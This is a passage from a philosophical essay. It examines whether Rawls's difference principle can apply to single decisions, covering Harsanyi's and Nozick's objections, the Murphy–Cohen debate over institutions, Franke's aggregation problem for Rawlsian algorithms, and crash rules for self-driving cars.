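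Defenders of the veil can reply that it only needs to hide who each person is, not what role each person has. The chooser can know that one person is a passenger, another is in a café and a third has run across a motorway, without knowing which of them he is. He could then choose a rule that treats them differently, such as "never drive onto the pavement to save people on the road". Impartiality allows this, just as it allows a judge who ignores a driver's name and wealth to ask whether she went through a red light.

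This answers the complaint that a veil has to hide such facts, but Hübner and White raise another. A chooser who only wants to survive has no use for the facts, because he is as likely to be the person on the pavement as anyone on the road. If one death on the pavement prevents two on the road, he will want the car to leave the road, whatever he knows about their roles. We could tell him to count an uninvolved person's death as, say, three times as bad, and he would then want the car to stay on the road, but we would have chosen that number for our own moral reasons.

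The reply works better for a standing rule. If cars may leave the road whenever this saves lives, people can no longer feel safe on a pavement or in a café, and some will stay at home. A chooser behind the veil would dislike this whichever role he turned out to have. Hübner and White also note that fixed limits make a car's movements easier for other drivers to predict. These are self-interested reasons to protect uninvolved people, but a rule that saved enough lives could outweigh them. They depend on people knowing the rule beforehand, so a chooser who considered only one crash would have no reason to consider them.

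## Is the limit to institutions arbitrary?

The objection that a Rawlsian car rests on a category mistake depends on Rawls's decision to confine the difference principle to institutions. Harsanyi saw no good reason for this limit. He and Rawls argued about it between 1973 and 1975, starting from a case about a doctor and two patients. Other critics have since attacked the limit on different grounds.

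### The doctor's dose

In his May 1973 critique, Harsanyi treats a doctor with one dose of antibiotic and two pneumonia patients as a complete society. He argues that the difference principle would wrongly give the dose to the patient who also has terminal cancer rather than to the otherwise healthy one, who would gain far more from it.

Harsanyi's next example is a society of two people who have all the material goods they need, plus some spare resources that cannot be divided. The resources could pay either for lessons in higher mathematics for one of them, who has exceptional talent and a passion for the subject, or for training for the other, who has a severe intellectual disability and might learn to tie his shoelaces. Harsanyi thought the difference principle again favoured the smaller benefit. He added that in a large society it would require a very expensive treatment that helped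 the worst-off person very slightly, no matter how many others had to give up higher education to pay for it.

Harsanyi expected Rawls to welcome these results. Rawls had connected the difference principle with Kant's idea that people should treat one another as ends and not only as means. Harsanyi supposed Rawls would say that a society that denied the cancer patient the drug was treating him as a mere means. Harsanyi replied in advance that refusing someone a drug he has no prior right to does not use him as a mere means. If it did, giving the cancer patient the drug would use the healthy patient in the same way, and the healthy patient would lose much more.

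In his 1974 paper, Rawls wrote that his criterion was not meant for small-scale situations, such as "how a doctor should treat his patients or a university its students", because it was "a macro not a micro principle". He did not defend giving the drug to the cancer patient. Income tax is a good example of the large-scale use he had in mind, and economists had recently taken an interest in the criterion as a guide to it.

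Harsanyi's paper did not appear until June 1975, so he had time to add a postscript, in which he called this defence "singularly inept". He wrote that his examples had nothing to do with scale. A government that allocates medical staff and money has to decide whether to give priority to the patients who would benefit most or to the most hopelessly ill, and in a large country this affects several hundred thousand people. The education example is just as easy to enlarge. Harsanyi asked whether Rawls seriously believed that one set of moral principles applied to situations involving more than some number *x* of people and a different set to the rest, and if so, what determined *x*.

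### Size and kind

Harsanyi is right that no such number exists, and Rawls invited the question by writing about "small-scale situations". But Rawls could have given a better answer, which is that the difference principle is for comparing the lifetime prospects of income classes under different institutions. Patients aren't an income class, whether there are two of them or a few hundred thousand.

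A principle can have a limited scope that does not depend on size. Proportional representation, for example, gives each party a share of the seats that matches its share of the votes. It works for a village council with five seats but not for the presidency of a country with 300 million people, because a single office cannot be divided among parties. Nobody thinks this limit refutes proportional representation.

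Harsanyi's result may be reversed if we enlarge the antibiotic case and apply the difference principle as Rawls applied it to taxes. Suppose the lowest income class has a million members. Each year, 100 otherwise healthy members and 100 with terminal cancer catch this pneumonia, and there are 100 doses for them. A dose would give a healthy patient 40 more years and a cancer patient six more months.

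| Who gets the 100 doses | Years of life gained by the class | Average gain per member |
|---|---|---|
| Otherwise healthy patients | 4,000 | About 35 hours |
| Cancer patients | 50 | About 26 minutes |

A typical low-paid worker, who could become either kind of patient, has better prospects if the otherwise healthy patients get the drug. Harsanyi thought common sense required this too. He thought Rawls's theory required the opposite because he treated the sickest patient as the least advantaged person, whereas Rawls would look at the prospects of a whole income class.

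This defence of Rawls is incomplete. Years of life are not on his list of primary goods, so the calculation already stretches his theory. The result also depends on who falls ill. If all the healthy patients were well paid and all the cancer patients were poor, the doses would go to the cancer patients, because the lowest income class would then gain 50 years instead of none. A health minister could reasonably find it strange to ration antibiotics by patients' pay rather than their illness.

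The education example is harder for Rawls to set aside, because he includes public education among the institutions that keep background conditions fair. In *A Theory of Justice*, he says the difference principle would direct educational resources towards improving the long-term expectations of the least favoured, which may sometimes mean giving more attention to the better endowed. So a society could pay for the mathematician's lessons if her work would eventually raise the incomes of low-paid workers. But Rawls leaves Harsanyi's other person out of the comparison, because he postponed the question of what society owes to people whose capacities are outside the normal range. Postponing it may be sensible, but it does not show that the difference principle would treat such people well.

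Rawls still gives the doctor no principle for her choice. Harsanyi's principle of average utility covers the doctor, the health minister and the tax authority, which is an advantage if its answers are right.

Harsanyi thought the gap between the two theories was worse than that. He quoted Rawls's warning that counterexamples need care because all theories are presumably mistaken in places, and the question is which is the best approximation overall. Harsanyi replied that a counterexample to a theory's most fundamental principle is much more serious than one to a detail. He also argued that we should compare two theories where they lead to clearly different conclusions. Both points are sound, but they assume that the difference principle leads to some conclusion about the dose. If it doesn't, Rawls's theory is incomplete here, and showing that the theory is mistaken would take a different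 argument.

Rawls and Harsanyi were closer on taxation than the tone of the postscript suggests. Harsanyi accepted maximin as an approximate guide to the best income distribution or tax rates. It is useful there because economists can apply it without knowing in detail how much satisfaction each person gets from money.

### Testing a principle on small cases

Nozick (1974), in *Distributive Justice*, a chapter of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, objected to the limit for a different reason. People have little confidence in their judgments about a whole society, because it is too complicated to take in, but they are often surer about small situations. Rawls thought people should adjust their principles and their considered judgments until the two fit together, a state he called reflective equilibrium. Nozick argued that testing principles on small imaginary cases is an important part of this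 process for many people. If a principle gives unacceptable results in those cases, its defender should explain which features of the basic structure make it acceptable for a whole society.

In one of Nozick's small cases, students have taken an examination but have not seen their marks. Suppose three students have earned 90, 60 and 30. They know only that the marks add up to 180, and they must agree on how to divide that total. They would probably settle on 60 each. If the total depended on how they divided it, they might agree to make the lowest mark as high as possible. Because they do not know what they wrote, they would have no self-interested reason to prefer the examiner's marks. Nozick concluded that people behind a veil of ignorance treat whatever they are dividing as if it had fallen from heaven and nobody had a prior claim to any of it.

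Rawls would not mark an examination behind a veil, as the students do in Nozick's example. Under the examination's own rules, the student who writes the best answers is entitled to the best mark. The difference principle might affect how much people with good marks go on to earn, but not the marks themselves. Nozick's example is a better objection to anyone who uses a veil for single decisions. In a crash, such a person could easily overlook who had the right of way, just as the students overlook who wrote what.

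Nozick anticipated part of this reply. He could think of only one reason to disregard small-scale tests, which was that people in small situations already have entitlements, while Rawls's principles determine what entitlements there are. He answered that some entitlements, such as a person's entitlement to his own eyes, do not seem to come from institutions. If society must make the position of the worst-off as good as possible, it might force a sighted person to give one eye to a blind person. Nozick conceded that such examples sound slightly hysterical, but he pointed out that a society could make compulsory transplants part of its fundamental institutions, so limiting the principles to institutions would not rule them out.

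Rawls's first principle does rule them out. The basic liberties include freedom from physical assault and dismemberment, and they take priority over the difference principle. So the limit to institutions does not protect the difference principle from Nozick's example, and the principle could have terrible results if a society adopted it alone. This matters for engineers, who tend to use the part of Rawls's theory about the worst-off without the liberties.

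Nozick also supplied one of the best reasons for thinking that part of a society cannot be a test of the difference principle. Suppose that a society has three groups of equal size and can choose between two economic systems, which give them these shares of primary goods:

| | Bottom group | Middle group | Top group |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 10 | 20 | 50 |
| System B | 9 | 30 | 40 |

The difference principle selects system A, because the bottom group has 10 under A and 9 under B. If the bottom group had never existed, the lowest share would be 20 under A and 30 under B, so the principle would select B, even though the other two groups' shares are unchanged. Nozick called principles with this property "organic".

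We therefore can't tell whether the middle group's share is just if we look only at the middle and top groups. The people in a hospital ward or a road accident are likewise only a fragment of a society, and knowing who is worst off among them does not tell us who is worst off in the society. Nozick, by contrast, held that people are entitled to whatever they acquired fairly, and one can check a single person's entitlement without considering everyone else. Since his own principles can be tested on a small scale, it isn't surprising that he expected principles of justice to pass such tests.

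This reply does not work against Harsanyi, because he stipulated that his doctor and two patients were a complete society. The better answer is that no economic system shapes these three people's prospects, and that they did not produce the antibiotic together.

In *Nozick's "secret" macro-micro objection to Rawls*, Edward finds a further objection scattered through Nozick's book. Rawls complained that utilitarianism does not take seriously the distinction between persons, because it lets gains to some people make up for losses to others. Edward argues that this complaint depends on small cases, such as killing one innocent person to benefit everyone else. If so, Rawls uses small cases against utilitarians but refuses to let critics use them against him.

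But utilitarians usually say that their principle covers single acts as well as institutions, so a single killing is a fair test of it. Rawls made no such claim for the difference principle. He could also make his complaint using an institution, such as a system of slavery that made the majority richer.

### Do institutions need principles of their own?

So far, Rawls can answer his critics by saying that the difference principle was only meant for institutions. Liam Murphy and G. A. Cohen questioned whether a fundamental principle of justice could apply only to institutions. Rawls's position in this debate is called dualism, which Farrelly (2005), in *Dualism, Incentives and the Demands of Rawlsian Justice*, defines as the view that institutional design and personal conduct require two different kinds of practical principle at the fundamental level. In *Justice, Institutions, and Luck*,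 a review of a book by Kok-Chor Tan, Halliday (2013) quotes what is probably the most famous statement of dualism, Rawls's remark that principles for institutions "must not be confused with" principles for individuals.

In *Institutions and the Demands of Justice*, Murphy (1998) defends monism, the view that any fundamental principle for designing institutions also applies to what people do. He accepts that it usually makes sense to leave the pursuit of justice to institutions, since taxes and public services can achieve a great deal without overburdening anyone. But he considers this a practical arrangement for reaching an aim that everybody shares, and he thinks people still have that aim when the arrangement fails.

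Suppose a woman in a very unequal country wants to spend £1,000 on making it more just. She could give it to a campaign for a fairer tax system. If the money has a 1 in 10,000 chance of deciding whether the campaign succeeds, and the new system would be worth £5 million to the poorest people, her contribution is worth £500 to them on average. Or she could give them the £1,000 directly. If the purpose of just institutions is to improve the lives of the worst-off, it is hard to see why she should prefer the campaign. Rawls's duty to support just institutions seems to favour the campaign, although he also recognised a duty to help people in need.

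Harsanyi was also a monist in this sense, since he found it surprising that the most basic principles of morality should change with scale. Monists can still accept different everyday rules for governments and individuals, but they deny that the difference is fundamental. Harsanyi pointed out that people value freedom from burdensome moral obligations, so a utilitarian should favour a moral code that demands much less of them than constant self-sacrifice.

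Cohen's criticism concerned incentives. Suppose a surgeon would be content to work full-time for £80,000 a year, but can get £150,000 by threatening to cut her hours. Patients need her, including poor ones, so the hospital pays. The inequality seems to satisfy the difference principle, because the worst-off would do even worse without it. Cohen objected that the inequality is necessary only because of the surgeon's threat. If she worked just as hard for £80,000, the remaining £70,000 could give 35 porters a raise of £2,000 each. Cohen thought that someone who sincerely believed inequalities must benefit the worst-off would not make such a threat. Murphy (2012) describes the argument as an attempt to show that Rawls's own theory, properly interpreted, allows far less inequality than Rawls supposed.

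Rawls could say that the surgeon's demand is a choice within the basic structure and not part of it. Cohen replied that Rawls could not draw this line consistently. Rawls included the family in the basic structure because of its profound effects on people's lives, but many of those effects come from habits and expectations that no law enforces, such as those about who gives up work to look after the children. If such habits belong to the basic structure, the habits of highly paid people seem to belong there too. Rawls could instead limit the basic structure to laws, but then he could not single it out for its profound effects, because unwritten customs have them too.

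In *Why the Basic Structure?* (2012), Hodgson explains that under this limit, individuals can meet the demands of justice by obeying the rules of a just basic structure and doing what is needed to sustain it. Their personal choices do not also have to benefit the worst-off as much as possible. The surgeon may bargain over her pay, take a less useful job or retire early.

The surgeon still may not be as selfish as she likes. Scheffler (2006), in *Is the Basic Structure Basic?*, defends Rawls's reasons for concentrating on institutions. He also argues, against Cohen, that this focus, whether or not one agrees with it, does not commit Rawls to meagre redistribution or to the unrestrained pursuit of self-interest. Under Rawls's principles for individuals, such as the duty to help others, it could be wrong for the surgeon to hold desperate patients to ransom. Cohen may therefore be right that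 her demand is unjust, or at least wrong, even if she has not violated the difference principle.

Applying the principle directly to individuals is also difficult in practice, because they may not be able to work out what it requires of them. A surgeon who wanted to take only a just salary would have to know what other surgeons would accept, how the hospital would spend the savings and how many people would train as surgeons for less money. Miklós (2011), in *The Basic Structure and the Principles of Justice*, argues that fundamental principles do not fully determine what a fair share is, and that institutions settle part of the question. If that is right, there may be no exact salary for the surgeon to discover until there are rules about pay and taxes, however much she knows.

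Part of the dispute may be about the word "justice". *On the Conceptual Status of Justice* traces many disagreements among egalitarians to two ways of understanding it. Cohen understood justice as one fundamental value among others, which makes it natural to think that a greedy choice can be unjust wherever someone makes it. The alternative is to understand principles of justice as those we should adopt for institutions after taking everything into account. Rawls was much closer to this view, and considered, for example, whether people could publicly understand the principles. But the dispute is also substantive, since Cohen thought the surgeon should accept less money and Rawls did not think the difference principle required her to.

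### If the limit falls

If Murphy or Cohen is right, it is harder to argue that applying the difference principle to a car's decisions is a category mistake. A monist could reply that the principle does rank the options in a single decision, at least in theory, by how much they improve the prospects of the worst-off group.

He could still be wrong about what it requires, though. The aim that a monist would carry over from institutions is to improve the worst-off group's prospects overall. Leben's procedure compares the lowest chances of survival in each crash, and the two can conflict. Take the crash with one passenger and four pedestrians, and suppose that 40 per cent of pedestrians in such crashes and 10 per cent of passengers belong to the lowest income class. These are the expected deaths among members of that class:

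- Brake: 4 × 0.95 × 0.4 + 0.01 × 0.1 = 1.521
- Swerve: 4 × 0.01 × 0.4 + 0.99 × 0.1 = 0.115

Under maximin the car brakes, which on these figures kills about thirteen times as many low-paid people as swerving would. If we count survival as part of their prospects, a monist who accepted the difference principle would have a strong reason to reject maximin here. In a wealthy district where the passengers were mostly low-paid carers on their way to work, the same principle could give the monist a reason to favour braking.

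Most people would find it repugnant for a car to choose whom to endanger based on their income, and a monist need not accept this. Murphy's claim covers every fundamental principle for institutions, so if the difference principle applies to personal conduct, the basic liberties and their priority do too. A monist might also reject the difference principle altogether, as Harsanyi did. Under monism, the same fundamental principles apply to institutions and individuals, but we need other arguments to find out what those principles are.

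The duty would also give a manufacturer little reason to concentrate on crashes. A company with £10 million to spend might do more for the worst-off by offering cheap rides to night-shift workers who have no bus than by improving its estimates of survival chances. In any case, Cohen criticised people's choices, such as demanding higher salaries, and cars don't make those choices. He would probably have been more interested in the engineers, who could accept lower pay so that the rides cost less.

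## Whether fair single decisions add up to a fair society

Franke (2024) argues in *Rawlsian Algorithmic Fairness and a Missing Aggregation Property of the Difference Principle* that a society could satisfy the difference principle in each of its decisions and still not satisfy it overall. On this argument, engineers could not ensure a just society one decision at a time, even if the monists are right that the principle applies to single decisions as well as to institutions. Every algorithm that grants loans or ranks job applicants could do its best for the worst off among the people it assesses, and the society might still not satisfy the principle. Franke observes that many proposals for Rawlsian algorithms assume, without saying so, that satisfying the principle in each decision satisfies it overall.

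Franke's argument draws on David Schmidtz's book *Elements of Justice* (2006), and the worry was already familiar in machine learning. Binns (2021), in *Egalitarian justice and machine learning*, asked whether designers should build "overarching political principles" into individual classifiers, and listed "fallacies of composition" among the difficulties. A fallacy of composition assumes that whatever is true of the parts must be true of the whole, such as concluding that a house weighs less than four kilograms because each of its bricks does.

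Franke's objection differs from the charge of a category mistake. He can grant that it makes sense to ask whether one loan satisfies the difference principle, so his objection would stand even if Murphy or Cohen were right about institutions.

### Two traders and two years of loans

Imagine that a city lends money to two market traders, Ana and Ben. Each year its program can lend them equal amounts or lend most of the money to one of them. In the first year, Ben has a chance to take over a bigger stall, so he could make better use of a large loan. In the second year, Ana has the same chance. The table gives each trader's gain in thousands of pounds:

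| | Ana | Ben | Lower gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1, equal loans | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Year 1, large loan to Ben | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Year 2, equal loans | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Year 2, large loan to Ana | 5 | 1 | 1 |

If the program follows maximin each year, it makes equal loans both times, and each trader gains 4 in total. If it makes the unequal loans both times, each gains 6. Choosing what is best for the worse-off trader in each decision therefore leaves both traders poorer than they could have been.

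The example works only if the lowest figures differ between the options. A version that has circulated online offers (2, 5) or (2, 2) in the first round and (6, 2) or (2, 2) in the second, and assumes that a Rawlsian must choose equality both times. The worst-off person gets 2 under every option, so leximin breaks the tie by comparing what the other person gets, and selects the unequal option in each round. The total is (8, 7), so local decisions cause no loss. The problem is harder to avoid in Ana and Ben's case, because leximin also selects equal loans there.

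Giving the program a memory, so that it compares the traders' running totals each year, does not help Ana and Ben. In the first year, the totals are the same as that year's gains, so the program makes equal loans. In the second, a large loan to Ana would produce totals of 7 and 3, while equal loans would produce 4 and 4, so it makes equal loans again. To reach (6, 6), it has to plan for both years, letting Ana fall behind in the first so that it can make this up to her in the second.

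A memory does help with a related problem, which can arise in a single decision. Suppose Ana has 10 and Ben has nothing. Equal loans would leave them with 12 and 2, and a large loan to Ben would leave them with 11 and 5. A program that counts only this year's gains makes equal loans, although Ben is much poorer and would be better off with the large one. Real lending programs often have this problem, since the least successful applicant for a mortgage may be far richer than people who never apply.

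### Why the minimum does not add up

Write *x*ᵢₜ for what person *i* gains in decision *t*. Then, for any series of decisions,

minᵢ (*x*ᵢ₁ + *x*ᵢ₂ + …) ≥ minᵢ *x*ᵢ₁ + minᵢ *x*ᵢ₂ + …

The left side is the total gain of whoever gains least overall. The right side is the sum of the lowest gain in each decision, whoever had it. Applying maximin to every decision maximizes the right side, provided that one choice does not change the options in the next. But the difference principle is about the left side, which can be larger because different people may gain least in different decisions. With unequal loans, the left side is 6 and the right side is 2.

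The two sides are equal when the same person comes last every time. If Ana did worse than Ben under every option in every year, maximin in each decision would give her the highest total she could get. So Franke's objection has least force where disadvantage is most persistent. If the same people are at the bottom in lending, hiring and housing, a rule that protects the bottom in each may serve them fairly well. (It could still miss something, if those people would gain more from one large loan than from several small favours.)

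Other principles do not have this difficulty. A utilitarian who picks the largest total in every decision also gets the largest total overall, again provided that the choices are independent. Equal shares in every decision add up to equal shares overall. Nozick held that if people start with just holdings and make only just transfers, the result is just, but Rawls denied this because fair transactions can erode fair background conditions. Some of Rawls's own requirements also add up, such as the right to vote, which everybody keeps if no decision takes it away from anybody.

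Paseau and Saunders (2015), in *Fairness and Aggregation*, raise the problem for theories of fairness in general. Two unfair distributions can cancel out, as the unequal loans do, and two distributions that are fair separately can be unfair when combined. For example, two nurses are available on Christmas night, and one has to work. Choosing either is acceptable in any one year, since someone has to lose the holiday, but choosing the same nurse ten years running is unfair. Maximin and leximin, applied to each decision separately, would not rule this out, because the two options are tied every time.

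Wintein and Heilmann (2018) report in *Theories of Fairness and Aggregation* that Paseau and Saunders proved no non-trivial theory of fairness can be aggregative, and concluded that such theories are problematic or at least incomplete. Wintein and Heilmann reply that some theories escape this result, especially those based on cooperative game theory, the mathematical study of what groups can achieve together and how they might divide it.

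The Shapley value, a well-known rule from that field, shows how. With two people, it gives each what they could earn alone plus half of what they gain by working together. Suppose two musicians could earn £100 and £40 alone at one party, or £200 as a duo. They gain £60 by playing together, so they take £130 and £70. At another party they could earn £20 and £60 alone, or £100 together, so they take £30 and £70. Over both parties, they receive £160 and £140. If they had treated the two parties as one job, worth £120 and £100 to them separately and £300 together, the rule would have given them the same amounts.

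The Shapley value is an exception, but it does little to support the difference principle, because it rewards people for what they contribute and gives no priority to the worst-off. Someone could adopt it so that fair single decisions add up to a fair society, but they would have to give up Rawls's view of fairness.

### If luck changes each time

Real opportunities don't alternate as neatly as Ana and Ben's, so a defender of local maximin might say that the program is right to refuse a gamble. Suppose there are ten rounds of loans, and in each round a coin toss decides which trader gains 5 and which gains 1. Equal loans would give each trader 20 in total.

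If Ana wins *k* tosses, she gains 10 + 4*k*. She does worse than she would have done with equal loans only if she wins two tosses or fewer, and the probability of this is

(1 + 10 + 45)/1024 = 56/1024, or about 5.5 per cent.

Ana gains 30 on average. Even the trader who does worse gains about 25 on average, still more than 20. With fifty rounds, her chance of falling below the equal-loan total drops to about 1 in 6,500.

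Strict maximin would still reject the coin tosses. In a city with a million traders, about 55,000 would be below 20 after ten rounds, and about 150 would be below the corresponding figure of 100 after fifty. But Rawls compares the expectations of social positions, not how the unluckiest people in them fare. If all these traders start in the same position, their expectations are 50% higher under the coin tosses, so the difference principle seems to permit them, at least if nobody becomes destitute along the way.

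The weak point is the assumption that each toss is independent. Lenders, landlords and employers may all consult the same credit record, which makes someone who loses one round more likely to lose the next. If the first toss is fair but its winner has an 80 per cent chance of winning each later round, Ana's chance of ending with less than 20 rises from 5.5 per cent to about 37 per cent. If the first winner always won, one trader would finish with 50 and the other with 10.

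The harm done by one algorithm's mistakes depends heavily on whether other algorithms make the same ones. A bank that rejects some good applicants more or less at random does them limited harm if other banks make different mistakes. But if every bank buys the same software, the same people are rejected everywhere, and examining one bank's decisions cannot reveal this.

Some evidence from simulations suggests that using maximin in separate decisions can improve a whole society. *Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm Learning Agents* describes computer agents that use maximin to choose their actions in a harvesting game. The norms that emerged among them produced more welfare, more fairness and a higher minimum than the norms that emerged among agents that did not use it. This is consistent with Franke, who claims only that upholding the principle locally does not guarantee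 the overall result. The comparison was with agents that lacked Rawlsian reasoning, so it does not show how the maximin agents would have fared against a plan for the society as a whole.

### From loans to crashes

Later decisions can make up for earlier ones only if they affect the same people. If the city gives a large loan to Ben instead of Ana this year, and to Carla instead of Dev next year, then Ana and Dev each end up with 1 when they could have had 2, and Carla's gain does nothing for Ana. A program whose applicants each apply only once therefore has more reason to protect the worst-off applicant in each decision, unless other institutions make up the difference.

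The gains must also be able to accumulate. Money is the clearest example, but even a large gain can come too late. If Ana needs a gain of at least 2 to pay her rent and gets 1, she may be out of business before her turn for the large loan comes. Jobs are a mixed case. A rejected applicant may find another job and catch up on income, but someone who fails to get a surgical training post at 28 might never practise as a surgeon.

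Later decisions cannot compensate someone who has died. Franke's argument therefore applies much more directly to lending and hiring than to Leben's crash procedure or a doctor with one ventilator.

We can extend it to crashes by adding up each person's risk beforehand, which gives the same structure as the loans. Suppose a city of a million people has 100 crashes a year like the one with one passenger and four pedestrians. On average, 3.81 people die in each crash if the car brakes and 1.03 if it swerves. If everyone is equally likely to be in any of the five positions, each person's yearly risk of dying in such a crash is 381 in a million if cars brake and 103 in a million if they swerve. Maximin makes the car brake in every crash, so it gives every resident more than three times the risk they would face if cars swerved.

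Maximin can even turn against itself if people's roles never change. Suppose that half the residents only ride and the other half only walk. These are their yearly risks of death, per million people in each group:

| | Cars brake | Cars swerve |
|---|---|---|
| People who only ride | 2 | 198 |
| People who only walk | 760 | 8 |

The higher yearly risk is 760 in a million if cars brake and 198 in a million if they swerve, so maximin applied to yearly risk selects swerving. The number of people on each side hardly ever affects the result of Leben's procedure in a single crash, but it matters here because every crash endangers four walkers and one rider. If only 100,000 people rode and the other 900,000 walked, however, swerving would expose the riders to a risk of 990 in a million, while braking would expose the walkers to about 422 in a million, so maximin would select braking.

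People could dispute whether these calculations are as strong an argument as the loans. Ana ends up with 6 instead of 4. A passenger who dies in a swerve had a lower risk at the start of the year, but she gained nothing from it in the end. Someone who thinks justice concerns how people's lives actually turn out may say that the lower risk was never a benefit to her, which is close to Keeling's complaint about treating a chance of survival as a primary good. But people have reason to care about their risks before they know what will happen, and anyone choosing a rule for cars has to choose it then.

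### One algorithm for everything

A defender of Rawlsian algorithms could accept all this and propose a larger algorithm. A government could use a single program to set everybody's income tax, pay all benefits and adjust health insurance premiums every month. Nobody could opt out, and the legislature would decide the program's aim, much as it now passes tax laws. If the program maximised the prospects of the least advantaged, there would apparently be no separate decisions left to add up.

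Such a program would be part of the basic structure on any reading of Rawls. Gabriel, a research scientist at DeepMind, argues that egalitarian norms of justice apply to AI systems that help run a society's basic institutions. On his account, these systems should support citizens' rights, be open to public justification and promote fair outcomes, with particular attention to the worst-off. This doesn't require local maximin, since a system can promote a fair outcome for society without favouring the worst-off person in each decision.

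The usual objection to the proposal is that Rawls assesses the basic structure as a whole, and even a very large program is only one part of it. Suppose the program could raise the poorest tenants' benefits by £100 a month, but landlords would then raise their rents by £80. Alternatively, it could raise benefits by £60 without affecting rents. If it compares only its own payments, it will choose the £100 increase, and the tenants will gain £20 a month instead of £60.

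This is a good objection to a program that considers only its own payments, but not to every program that applies the difference principle. Rents also respond to tax laws, and if that made it impossible to apply the difference principle to one institution, no legislature could use the principle to choose a tax rate. A competent finance ministry tries to predict how landlords will respond and judges each policy by its effect on tenants' prospects. A program could do the same, although its predictions might be poor.

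Time is a greater difficulty, because even a single program that makes every decision makes them at different times. A medical student with no income may be among the poorest people in the country this month and among the richest in fifteen years. If the program maximised the lowest income every month, it might tax a hospital porter to support her, although she will earn several times as much as he will over their lives. Rawls compares prospects over a complete life, so the program would have to do the same instead of making a separate maximin calculation each month. Giving every decision to one program removes the problem only if the program evaluates the whole series.

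There are simpler ways to aim at the whole. The Institute for Fiscal Studies' *Unjust inequalities* (2021) discusses maximin as a standard for an entire economy. It argues that most of what people earn is, in effect, a gift from circumstances they did nothing to bring about, and proposes taxing income and wealth to pay everyone the highest basic income that a society can sustain. The word "sustain" is important, because very high taxes may shrink the economy that pays for the income. With some invented figures:

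| Tax rate | Average income before tax | Basic income the tax could fund |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | £38,000 | £11,400 |
| 50% | £34,000 | £17,000 |
| 70% | £22,000 | £15,400 |

Maximin selects the 50 per cent rate because someone with no other income gets £17,000 at that rate. Nobody has to work out who is worst off in any particular loan or job application. Other rules govern those decisions, and the policy raises the minimum income whatever their outcome.

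A response to Franke, *If the Difference Principle Won't Make a Real Difference in Algorithmic Fairness* (2024), reaches a similar conclusion. It uses examples and simulations to argue that applying the difference principle locally is not enough to make a society fair, and suggests that a basic income or a tax on billionaires might do more. It is more critical of Rawlsian political philosophy and calls for collective action on broader patterns of inequality.

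These proposals are for governments, but a bank still has to decide what its lending program should do. *Navigating Fairness Measures and Trade-Offs* (2023) accepts that Rawls did not intend his account to govern every algorithmic decision, but argues that the principles should also apply on a smaller scale because companies' actions seriously affect how society is structured. The premise is true of a large bank, but it supports a different conclusion. If the bank matters because of its effects on society, it should ask how its lending as a whole changes the prospects of people with the least. That may mean giving Ben the large loan this year and Ana the large one next year.

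The bank could also use maximin without claiming Rawls's support. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) describes the difference principle as maximin applied in a particular context under specific boundary conditions, and calls the rule "maxmin" where the context differs from Rawls's. A bank that uses this name makes no promise about society, so Franke's argument does not refute its position. But the bank has to explain why the worst result among this month's applicants deserves priority, and wanting to make society fairer is no longer a sufficient reason.

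## When a machine's decision rule works like an institution

A self-driving car's manufacturer settles most of the choice between braking and swerving months or years before a crash. Its engineers develop the software without knowing who will be on the road, and the company installs it in every car. This gives a defender of Rawlsian machines a good reply to the charge of a category mistake. He can agree that the difference principle does not apply to a single swerve, but answer that engineers program a rule for a million cars, which looks more like a law than an individual act.

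### Deciding in advance, for everyone

Nyholm and Smids, in *The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars* (2016), find three important differences between crash software and the trolley problem, the puzzle about when someone may kill one person to save five from a runaway trolley. The person in the puzzle decides alone and on the spot, whereas manufacturers and regulators plan for crashes that have not happened yet. The puzzle also leaves out legal and moral responsibility. Finally, the outcome of each choice in the puzzle is known, while car designers have to work with risks.

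Himmelreich (2020), in *Ethics of Technology needs more Political Philosophy*, gives an example that involves no dilemma. A left turn across oncoming traffic is fairly dangerous, but the risk of any one turn is small enough for a driver to ignore, though not for someone designing a fleet. If the fleet makes 20 million such turns a day and one in 10 million injures somebody, there are two injuries a day, or about 730 a year. Sending every car around the block instead might add a minute to each journey, or 38 years of people's time every day. Somebody has to decide whether preventing the injuries justifies the extra time, a question that a driver waiting at one junction would never notice.

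Himmelreich treats such questions as collective decisions, which belong to political philosophy more than to individual ethics. People disagree about them for good reasons, and within limits they should be free to act on their own views. Himmelreich also points out that even if everyone agreed that eating meat was wrong, we might still deny that a private company had the authority to regulate it.

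Brändle and Schmidt, in *Autonomous Driving and Public Reason*, add that rules for self-driving cars affect fundamental rights. Cars endanger life and bodily integrity, and restrictions on cars limit people's freedom of movement, so the rules have to establish which right gives way when two conflict. They want rules that citizens can support because of convictions they share, since a bargain between, say, carmakers and cyclists might last only until one side gained the upper hand.

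All this makes a strong case for treating crash software as a policy. But a rule can be general and fixed in advance without having anything to do with institutions. If a woman resolves never to lend money to friends, her rule covers every future request, and she adopts it without knowing who will ask. Nobody would test it by its effect on the lowest income class. So the difference principle doesn't apply to software just because the software contains a rule.

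The reply also does little to support Leben's procedure. If software is like legislation, programmers should compare whole rules by their effects on everybody the rules cover, but Leben's car compares the individuals in one crash. The two comparisons can give opposite results, as they did for the city where half the residents only rode and half only walked. A legislator who used maximin to choose a rule might choose one that requires cars to save the larger number, or simply to brake and stay in lane.

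### Do crash dilemmas ask the wrong question?

If the rule for cars is a political matter, puzzles about a single crash may seem irrelevant. Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, calls this the Wrong Question Argument and finds it in earlier work by Himmelreich. Himmelreich held that a society needs a compromise between its members' values, and that a solution based on contested moral principles is unlikely to be widely accepted.

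Keeling agrees that a rule for cars needs broad acceptance, but denies that acceptance is enough. Legislatures rely partly on moral arguments when they ban theft and murder, and most people accept those laws. If a majority wanted cars to spare the rich first, there would still be a moral reason to refuse. So we need to know what matters morally in a crash, and Keeling thinks imaginary cases help us find out. In one, a motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. A car can brake and let him hit the crowd, or accelerate into him, which would kill him and save the crowd. Keeling thinks it is morally permissible for the car to brake. If he is right, minimising harm is not the only thing that matters, and we can learn this even if no such crash ever happens. He compares such cases to the ideal gas law, which helps us understand real gases even though it describes gases that do not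 exist.

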